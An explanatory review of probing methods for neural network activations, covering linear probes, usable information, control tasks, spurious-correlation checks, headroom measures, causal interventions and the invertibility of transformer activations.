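# What information about the external world can be decoded from a neural network's internal activations

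## What a probe is and what it can show

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. These steps are grouped into layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers. They are a by-product of training, which adjusts the network's weights, the constants in its arithmetic, until the outputs are good enough.

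Probing tests what information a network's activations carry. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations, labels each input with some fact about it, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict that fact, called the target, from the activations. The network stays unchanged. If the probe predicts the target accurately for inputs it wasn't trained on, the target is decodable. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists some targets that researchers have recovered from language models, including the grammatical tree of a sentence, the truth of a statement, and the correct answer to a question that the model got wrong.

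*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea of probing to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s. In a typical experiment, volunteers in a scanner look at stripes, and a classifier learns to tell the direction of the stripes from the pattern of activity across a patch of cortex. By 2015 Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues were training classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes these as perhaps the first such studies in language processing. A year later several groups applied the method to the inner layers of networks. One of the resulting papers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), called the classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

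### Tokens and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that depends only on which token it is. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

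Both parts add their result to what is already there. The running vector for each token is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

h(layer ℓ) = h(start) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output).

The vector for "bat" is therefore the same in every text when it enters the network, but a few layers later it differs between a text about baseball and a text about caves. Each probing result applies to a particular layer and token. Researchers often choose the last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only its activation can depend on the whole prompt.

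### Fitting a probe and scoring it

A linear probe predicts a target t from an activation h using only a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·h + b. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b.

For a numerical target, such as a latitude, the usual method is ridge regression. It picks the w and b that minimise

Σ (tᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training examples. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and not many more examples would fit the noise. The solution has a closed form: if A is the table of activations with one row per example, then after subtracting the means from A and t, w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀt.

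For a yes-or-no target, logistic regression squeezes the weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and minimises the log loss, −Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], usually with the same penalty. For more than two classes the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class and softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities. This is the form that Alain and Bengio used. Some researchers put a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, which makes the probe nonlinear.

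Three scores are common in the literature. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, and it means little unless compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. R² is the fraction of the target's variance that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, but on new data it can fall far below 0.

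*LUMOS* (2026) follows the usual procedure in one experiment. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, takes the last token's activation at every layer, and fits a separate logistic regression per layer to tell correct from incorrect. It then picks the layer with the best AUC on a development set and evaluates that layer's probe on the test set. Choosing the layer on the test set would inflate the score, since the best of thirty or forty noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

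### Shannon information and usable information

It is tempting to say that a probe measures how much information the activations contain. In the standard sense of the word, due to Claude Shannon, this leads to an awkward result. The mutual information I(T;X) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about T. A fixed network computes its activations H from the input X alone, H = f(X), so anyone who has X learns nothing further about T from H. It follows that

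I(T;H) ≤ I(T;X).

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because X and H together carry exactly I(T;X) about T, and H alone cannot carry more than the pair. In Alain and Bengio's example, whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, all of it is in the pixels, and no layer can add to it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that if different sentences always produce different activations, a mild assumption, then the activations of BERT, an early transformer, hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A perfect probe would then teach us about the language and nothing about BERT. Neuroscientists had already met this problem and called it "decoding from the retina". Everything a person can recognise by sight can in principle be decoded from the retina, even though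 the retina does not recognise objects.

The way out is to ask how much a limited decoder can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it carries as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text, yet a reader without the key gets nothing from it. Their definition fixes a class V of allowed decoders, for instance all logistic regressions. Let Lᵥ(T) be the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V reaches without seeing the activations, and Lᵥ(T | H) the lowest it reaches with them. The usable information is the difference:

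Iᵥ(H → T) = Lᵥ(T) − Lᵥ(T | H).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so an ordinary regression score measures it. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can grow as the network processes its input.

The two quantities differ in a small example. The target T is the XOR of two independent random bits, x₁ and x₂, so it is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. A layer computes a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

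| x₁ | x₂ | T | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − 2a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Linear regression fails on the raw bits. T is 1 half the time whatever the value of x₁, and the same is true for x₂, so the best weights are zero and R² is 0. A linear threshold does a little better, since the rule "answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds one half" is right in three of the four cases. No linear threshold is right in all four, because it would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero but b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be at or below zero, and both pairs have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. After the layer, a₁ − 2a₂ equals T exactly, so R² is 1 and a threshold at one half is always right. The Shannon information about T is one bit both before and after the layer, but the information usable by logistic regression rises from zero to one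 bit. The layer makes T easier to read even though it loses some information about the input, the difference between 01 and 10.

Real networks show the same rise. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the picture, and the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Part of that drop comes from their set-up, which reduced each channel to a single number, so the probe had three numbers to work with at the input and 2,048 at the end. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in which the probe reads a score written in the prompt from the activation at the score's own token. R² is low in the first third of the layers and peaks above 0.85 in the last third, although the score was in the input from the start. Such a rise need not come from learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain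 and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Usable information depends on the choice of V, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the Shannon quantity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that this quantity was never the goal, and treat the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the target. The XOR example supports their view. A probe with one hidden layer could compute the XOR itself and score perfectly on the raw bits, so its score would not show whether the network had computed anything. But a low score from a linear probe shows only that this kind of probe failed, because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, the later layers of a network are not linear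 and may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

### Where a decoded fact comes from

The input fully determines some targets. For example, the ordered list of moves in a board game determines where every piece stands, so a program with the rules could compute the position from the text alone. When a probe decodes the position from the activations, the question is how much of that computation the network has already done.

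Other targets link the input to knowledge stored in the weights. For example, computing a city's latitude from its name requires a table of places. In Shannon's sense, the name still carries full information about the latitude, because mutual information ignores the work of looking it up. The probe tests whether the network's weights supply the table. This test requires cities that were absent from the probe's own training data, because a probe can memorise the labels it has seen.

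A target can also concern the training itself, such as whether the network learned a name early or late. The answer would be different for a second network trained on the same texts in a different order. We cover this case by letting the weights θ vary along with the input. The inequality then becomes I(T;H) ≤ I(T;X,θ), so the activations can contain information about training history only to the extent that it is reflected in the weights.

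A probe cannot decode a fact if neither the input nor the weights carry any information about it. For example, no probe can decode the result of a coin toss that happens in the next room after training has ended. If a probe reliably seems to do so, the input probably contains a hint or the data has a fault.

### Decodable, decodable beyond simple cues, and used

The weakest claim a probing study can make is that a target is decodable, and a good score on new examples is enough to support it. A stronger claim is that the target is decodable beyond simple cues. A probe for parts of speech may do well merely because most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with static word embeddings in eleven languages, and their estimate of information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five. A study making the stronger claim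 therefore needs to compare its probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from a simple description of the input without the activations.

Subtracting the baseline score can mislead, though. If the activations encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words, they would score below the baseline of static embeddings and still contain new information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, and take the difference between their scores. By this measure, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, retains information about parts of speech beyond the word itself into deeper layers than scoring the activations and the baseline separately suggests.

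The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that changing or removing it alters the output. A probe's score cannot establish this. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) gives a cautionary example from neuroscience. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, even though most cells in MT respond to direction and fewer than half in the primary visual cortex do.

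In networks, researchers can intervene directly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a linear probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the probe's directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Further interventions inside the attention step indicated that it does use the probe's directions, so the removal result does not show that depth is unused.

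The contrast is weaker in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and split the activations into thousands of components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked the components on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

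Barez and colleagues note that such an experiment can also give a null result, with behaviour unchanged, even when the network does use the removed information, because a second copy or another pathway may take over.

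## How probe results are checked against spurious correlations

A researcher fits a probe by adjusting its weights until its predictions are right, and the probe can use any feature that helps. If most pictures of horses also show grass, a probe for "horse" can score well by detecting grass. The link between grass and horses is then a spurious correlation, because it holds in the probe's data but isn't what the probe is meant to detect.

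### Probes that detect the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied networks trained on one task and probed for a different concept that correlates with it. In one of their datasets, the main task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is whether the text contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". Suppose the two labels agree in 90% of examples, and a network has discarded negation and represents only contradiction. A probe for negation can still reach 90% accuracy by predicting negation exactly when the sentences contradict each other. When Kumar and colleagues trained a network to discard negation, the accuracy of a negation probe stopped falling before it reached 50%, at a level that was higher when the two labels agreed more often. One therefore can't tell from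 this accuracy alone whether the network still represents negation.

One might expect the problem to disappear when the activations do contain the concept, in a form that a linear probe can read perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that it need not. Their argument concerns max-margin training, which looks for the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Take an activation with two entries, p for the concept and m for the main task, and four examples:

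| Concept label | p | m |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | 3 | −1 |
| no | −1 | −1 |
| no | −3 | 1 |

The sign of p always gives the concept label. A probe that uses p alone has its boundary at distance 1 from the nearest examples. A probe that uses p + m also classifies all four examples correctly, but its boundary is √2 (about 1.41) from the nearest ones. Max-margin training therefore produces p + m, and logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it runs long enough. The weight on m doesn't improve accuracy; it arises because m agrees with the label on the examples closest to the boundary.

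In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much probes can rely on spurious correlations in an image classifier, ResNet50. They trained a linear probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they also trained a decoy probe using only images that didn't contain it. The decoy was trained to distinguish 50 images that the standard probe had wrongly labelled as positive from other images without the object. On test images, half of which showed the object, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the decoys 74%.

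The standard and decoy probes also had similar weights. A probe's weights form a direction in activation space, known as a concept activation vector. The cosine similarity between standard and decoy vectors averaged 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the misclassified images may have shown things that resemble the object, so the similarity between the two probes may not be entirely due to background. But visualisations also suggested that the probes relied on background. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" gave weight to the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

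### Untrained networks and random labels

The easiest check is to run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe scores as well on the copy as on the trained network, the architecture and the input are enough to explain the result, and training may have contributed nothing.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied this check to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that process context. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on the second of these layers. It reached 96.3% when the context layers had random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The probe may have used different information in the two cases, so the small gap doesn't show that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Random layers preserve the identity of the word quite well, and a probe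 that can identify the word can usually predict its part of speech. A trained layer may have discarded some of that information and encoded grammar instead.

A probe that is more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one may still rely on a correlated cue, because training makes those cues easier to decode too. For example, if the horses in a dataset usually stand on grass, a horse probe will be more accurate on a network that has learned to recognise grass than on a random one, even if the network hasn't learned to recognise horses.

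Hewitt and Liang's own proposal, the control task, measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag for the word in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is useless here. To do well, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

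selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer thus added little accuracy but much more capacity to memorise. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, did not improve selectivity.

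Selectivity also helps interpret the near tie with the untrained network. It was 20.6 on the random layers and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. The probe could rely less on word identity in the trained layer and still did as well, so part of its score there must have come from something other than word identity.

Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a counterexample. Its method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, reached 74% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by that gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. If the control score depended only on the probe, the probe should have learned the random tags from any activations. The activations also affect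 the score, because they determine how easily a probe can recognise the word a tag was assigned to.

High selectivity, meaning that a probe does well on real labels and badly on random ones, rules out memorisation but not reliance on a correlated cue. A horse probe that detects grass would still be highly selective, because grass is correlated with the real labels but not with the random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target.

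A control task can target one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one to test for the effect of position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

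For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a counterpart of selectivity, 1 − (probe error / control error), where the control probe is trained on randomly permuted targets. This is a weaker test than selectivity because permuting the targets breaks their link to every cue, spurious or not, so the control does little better than predicting the average. If the control predicts exactly the average and the error is squared, the formula reduces to ordinary R².

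### Measuring what the activations add

Conditional probing is the method that Hewitt and colleagues applied to RoBERTa, which credits the activations H only with what they add to a baseline B. In the notation of usable information, it estimates

Iᵥ(H → T | B) = Lᵥ(T | B) − Lᵥ(T | B, H).

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to answer a question left over from the work on control tasks. Part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first context layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that this was because words are easier to recognise in the first. When Hewitt and colleagues scored the layers separately and subtracted the score of the word vectors, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of it came from word identity.

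The result depends on the baseline and on the class of probes. Any cue missing from B still counts in favour of the activations, as does anything the network computes from B that the probe could not. If B were the two bits of the XOR example, logistic regression would measure a full bit of new information in the layer, although the two bits already determine the answer. That result would support the claim that the network did the computation, but not that it drew on anything outside B.

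### New groups and broken correlations

A baseline can include only the cues a researcher has thought of. Testing the probe on a different kind of data may expose others. The usual random split doesn't do this, because it puts the same kinds of example into both halves. A horse probe that relies on grass will do well on the test half but fail on pictures of horses on a beach.

Kumar and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They call examples in which the concept and main-task labels disagree the minority group, since a correlation makes them rare. If A is a classifier's accuracy on this group and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier, which does not use the spurious feature, then

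spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|.

A classifier that gets 45% where a clean one gets 90% has a spuriousness score of 0.5. The clean classifier is trained on a subset in which the other label is constant and so cannot help. The score applies to main-task classifiers and, with the two labels exchanged, to probes. On a synthetic dataset, editing the spurious feature in the text gave a second measure, the change in the main classifier's output, which had a correlation of 0.83 with the spuriousness score.

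A more demanding check is to train the probe on one dataset and test it on another with different content and wording. Cues from the first dataset may no longer predict the target in the second, or may predict the opposite. In *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a classifier that used only wording was trained on statements about which number is larger. It then misclassified every statement about which number is smaller. A probe that passes does not depend on cues found only in its training data, though it may depend on a cue that both datasets share. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have used a cue or the new data may carry less information about the target.

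The strictest of these checks keeps the suspected cue in the data but makes it independent of the target. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one that did not contain the object. The standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, close to chance, while probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. Pasting an object onto a strange background can also change how the network processes the object, which may explain some of the drop. The smaller drop for the outline probes suggests that this is not the main factor, but those probes also started closer to chance.

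Researchers can also remove the correlation from the training data by including every combination of target and cue equally often, so that the cue alone predicts the target no better than chance. Studies of whether models recognise tests use this two-by-two design. A probe trained on balanced data can still rely on the cue. The four examples in the table above contain each combination once, yet the max-margin probe gives m as much weight as p, because the examples in which m disagrees with the label lie further from the boundary. A balanced test set helps to detect such reliance if it includes hard examples of all four combinations.

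### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's method places a probe's score on a scale from what simple cues provide to the best that the data allow. An R² of 0.6 may be at the bottom of this scale or near the top, and the checks above do not establish how high the score could have been.

Let I be the full input and O a simple description of it, chosen before looking at the probe's results. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from I:

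floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance in the target that O leaves unexplained. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom. No probe on the activations can beat the ceiling, since the network computes them from I. A probe can fall below the floor, because the activations may have lost part of O. The share of the headroom that the probe recovers is

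U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When the headroom is close to zero, a probe score reveals nothing about whether the network went beyond the simple description. Garg proves that this can happen in two ways, which a small example makes visible. Let T = O + cZ, where O and Z are independent normal variables with variance 1. The network receives O and a noisy measurement of Z, X = Z + noise, where the noise has variance s². Then

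headroom = c² / ((1 + c²)(1 + s²)).

If c is close to zero, the target barely depends on Z and the floor rises to the ceiling, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. Weak identification occurs when s² is very large, so the input carries almost no information about Z and the ceiling falls to the floor. In both cases even a perfect network would score no better than the floor. Garg's general bounds have the same structure. One shrinks as the target becomes less sensitive to the hidden variable, and the other shrinks as the extra evidence carries less information about that variable.

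To test the method, Garg trained small transformers on a task for which numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling. Each input described 32 studies of the same effect, with an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ² for each, and the network had to predict the true average effect. A good answer weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much the true effect varies from study to study. The network had to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of the weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling used the estimates as well.

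Garg then switched to much noisier studies. In the largest network the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the network's prediction error rose twelvefold. That looks like a breakdown of the network's internal representation, but the ceiling had fallen as well:

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
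| Share recovered, U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The noisier studies contained less information about τ², so this was mostly due to weak identification. A probe for τ² itself showed the same pattern, with R² falling from 0.64 to 0.34 while U went from 0.84 to 0.85. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the headroom, estimated with the same kind of probe, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the ratio of gain to headroom stayed at 0.95.

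Although the share stayed stable, the network's error rose from 3% above that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to about double that estimator's error on the new data. Some of that gap is unavoidable without knowing τ², but Garg did not calculate how much.

The same method applies to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A gene's measured activity varies between cells partly because the cells really differ and partly because of technical noise, which is lower when the machine reads more molecules per cell (the sequencing depth). The target combines both sources, like the sum of weights in the meta-analysis. The floor uses depth alone, and the ceiling uses depth and the observed counts. The true biological variation is unknown, so Garg estimated it from half of the cells and used the other half for everything else. Garg's names for the four datasets include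 the approximate number of cells.

| Dataset | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 52% |
| 40k lung | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 47% |
| 40k breast | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 28% |

After accounting for depth, scGPT does about equally well on the "10k human" and "20k donors" data, although its raw scores are 0.81 and 0.57. Depth alone accounts for 0.60 of the first score and 0.13 of the second. The share of the remaining gap to 0.97 that scGPT closes is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57 on "10k human" and (0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13) = 0.52 on "20k donors".

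How meaningful U is depends on how well O is chosen. When there is no obvious choice, Garg recommends trying a series of increasingly rich descriptions. Garg did this with TabPFN, a network for tabular data, after fine-tuning it on molecules and probing it for an orbital energy. The raw R² was 0.56, and the ceiling was 0.63. The floor was 0.38 when O contained the chemical composition and charge, and 0.39 when it also included shape and several physical properties. With the richer description, U fell only slightly, from 71% to 69%.

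U is also uncertain because, on real data, the floor and ceiling are estimated from fitted models, and underestimating either one inflates U. U becomes unstable when the gap between them is small. With a floor of 0.96 and a ceiling of 1, a one-point change in accuracy shifts U by 25 percentage points. For most language-model probes, nobody can estimate the ceiling, because tasks such as locating a city take knowledge that the probe's training data do not supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 in such cases, which can only lower a positive U. By this method, the input text accounts for much of the score of some published probes for place coordinates, Othello boards, truth and user attributes, but little of the score of others.

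### Changing the activations

All the checks so far leave the network running normally, so they cannot show that it uses the decoded information. Causal interventions change an activation h and test whether the output changes as predicted. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the three common operations are

adding: h + αv

erasing: h − (v·h)v

swapping: h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the activation for another input.

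Adding a direction is also called steering, and α sets its strength. Erasing removes the activation's component along v. Swapping replaces that component, or the whole activation, with its value on a different input.

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the direction represents the concept it is labeled with. In the four-example table, suppose the main-task classifier uses m but not p, and the probe for the concept has the direction p + m. Adding this direction raises m, which changes the classifier's answer. A researcher who trusts the label would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the concept.

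Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a related test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. They calculated whether a tiny step along a "dog" direction would raise ResNet50's probability for each of its 1,000 classes. The step raised the probability of dog breeds in about 70% of dog images, and of most other classes in about 50%. Results were strongly correlated across all their types of probe, even those that differed in how much they relied on the background. They take this as a sign that every type captures something of the concept. But a direction that mixes "dog" with dogs' usual surroundings would also raise the probability of dog breeds. Comparing the effect with that of steering along the suspected cue's own direction, and along random directions of the same length, helps narrow down the explanation.

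Erasure has a similar weakness. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, removes a concept from the activations and treats a drop in the network's performance as evidence that the network used the concept. Since one linear probe rarely captures all the information about a concept, the method trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats. In the four-example table, erasing the direction p + m turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2). For two of the four examples, m is now 0, so the classifier that reads only m has no information about them. Its accuracy drops, which leads to the false conclusion that it used p.

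Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on real networks. They trained classifiers that did not use the concept, so erasing it should not have affected them. In the synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. Repeated erasure reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation. The same happened on the contradiction task whenever the labels were correlated, and accuracy fell below 60% on two Twitter datasets. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. When κ was 0.8 and accuracy had just begun to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

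Other methods train the network to produce activations from which a probe cannot predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues found that this left much of the concept in place and could make a classifier that had not used the concept start using it. Later work combines this training with projection by searching for the projection that most reduces a probe's accuracy, in some cases with an exact formula. Even an exact method has to alter the feature m if m correlates with the concept's label, because a linear probe could otherwise predict the label from m. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the concept.

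Steering with a large α can push the activation to values that no real input produces. Swapping in a whole activation from another input avoids this, because the network does produce that activation, but it also carries over every difference between the two inputs. Exchanging the activations for a horse on grass and a cow in a barn changes both the animal and the scene, so the inputs should differ in the target and as little else as possible. Swapping only the component along v is more selective, but if v mixes the target with a cue, the swap changes both.

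Failed interventions are no easier to interpret. The network may hold a second copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues warn. For example, if two entries of an activation both equal a yes-or-no target, coded as 1 and 0, and the next layer takes the larger of them, setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing, although the network uses both. The intervention may also come too late, after the network has copied the information to later tokens, or be too weak to push a later nonlinear step over its threshold. The probe's direction may also differ from the one the network uses, since the researcher chose it for how accurately it predicts the target. A null result is therefore stronger evidence that the network does not use a feature when the same intervention, at the same layer and strength, does change the output for a feature that the network is known to use.

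## How much of the input survives the layers

When a probe fails, the network may have discarded the information, or the activations may still contain it in a form the probe cannot read. In exact arithmetic, a language model almost never discards any information about its prompt, although much of it becomes very hard to read. In an image classifier, by contrast, a linear decoder often recovers less than half of what a deep layer received.

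### Why different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, all possible prompts produce different activations at their last token in a transformer that processes text from left to right. This property, called injectivity, matters for decoding because no decoder could tell apart two prompts with the same activation. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn from a continuous random distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps in training. It holds even though some parts of a transformer lose information when taken alone. Normalization, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double give almost the same result.

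A toy model shows the idea. Its vocabulary has three words, a, b and c, with the values 1, 2 and 4. The activation for the first word of a prompt is the word's value. The activation for the second word is its own value plus w times the value of the first, so the weight w does the job of attention. With w = 0.6, the nine two-word prompts have these activations at their second word:

| First word | then a | then b | then c |
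|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| b | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| c | 3.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

All nine are different. The prompts "b b" and "c a" would collide only if 2 + 2w = 1 + 4w, which means w = 0.5. Across all pairs of two-word prompts, 15 values of w cause a collision, and a w drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling any of them.

The proof for real transformers starts from the fact that their operations are real-analytic in the weights, which means that a convergent power series describes them near every point. This is true of multiplication, the exponentials in attention, normalization and the smooth functions inside the MLPs, and it remains true when a network chains them together. For two prompts s and s′, the squared distance between their last-token activations r,

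h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

is therefore an analytic function of the weights θ. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. To rule out "zero everywhere", one needs a single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the layers, so that the activation is just the vector for that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the first token that differs to the end.

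Parameters initialized at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in a set without volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability is also zero for all pairs together.

Training could still undermine the result by moving many starting weights to the same value, one at which two inputs collide. If training in the toy model minimises (w − 0.5)²/2 with a step size of 1, the gradient is w − 0.5, so a single step takes every starting weight to exactly 0.5, where "b b" and "c a" collide. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent on a transformer with step sizes below 1 does not do this. A step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. In the toy model, a step size of 0.5 halves the distance between w and 0.5 each time, so w never reaches 0.5 unless it starts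 there.

The theorem guarantees that the activations differ, but not by how much. In the toy model, the activations for the two prompts become arbitrarily close after enough steps. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from activations to the model's output probabilities, again without guaranteeing how large the difference is.

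### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from its activations. The algorithm needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. It relies on the fact that each activation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it.

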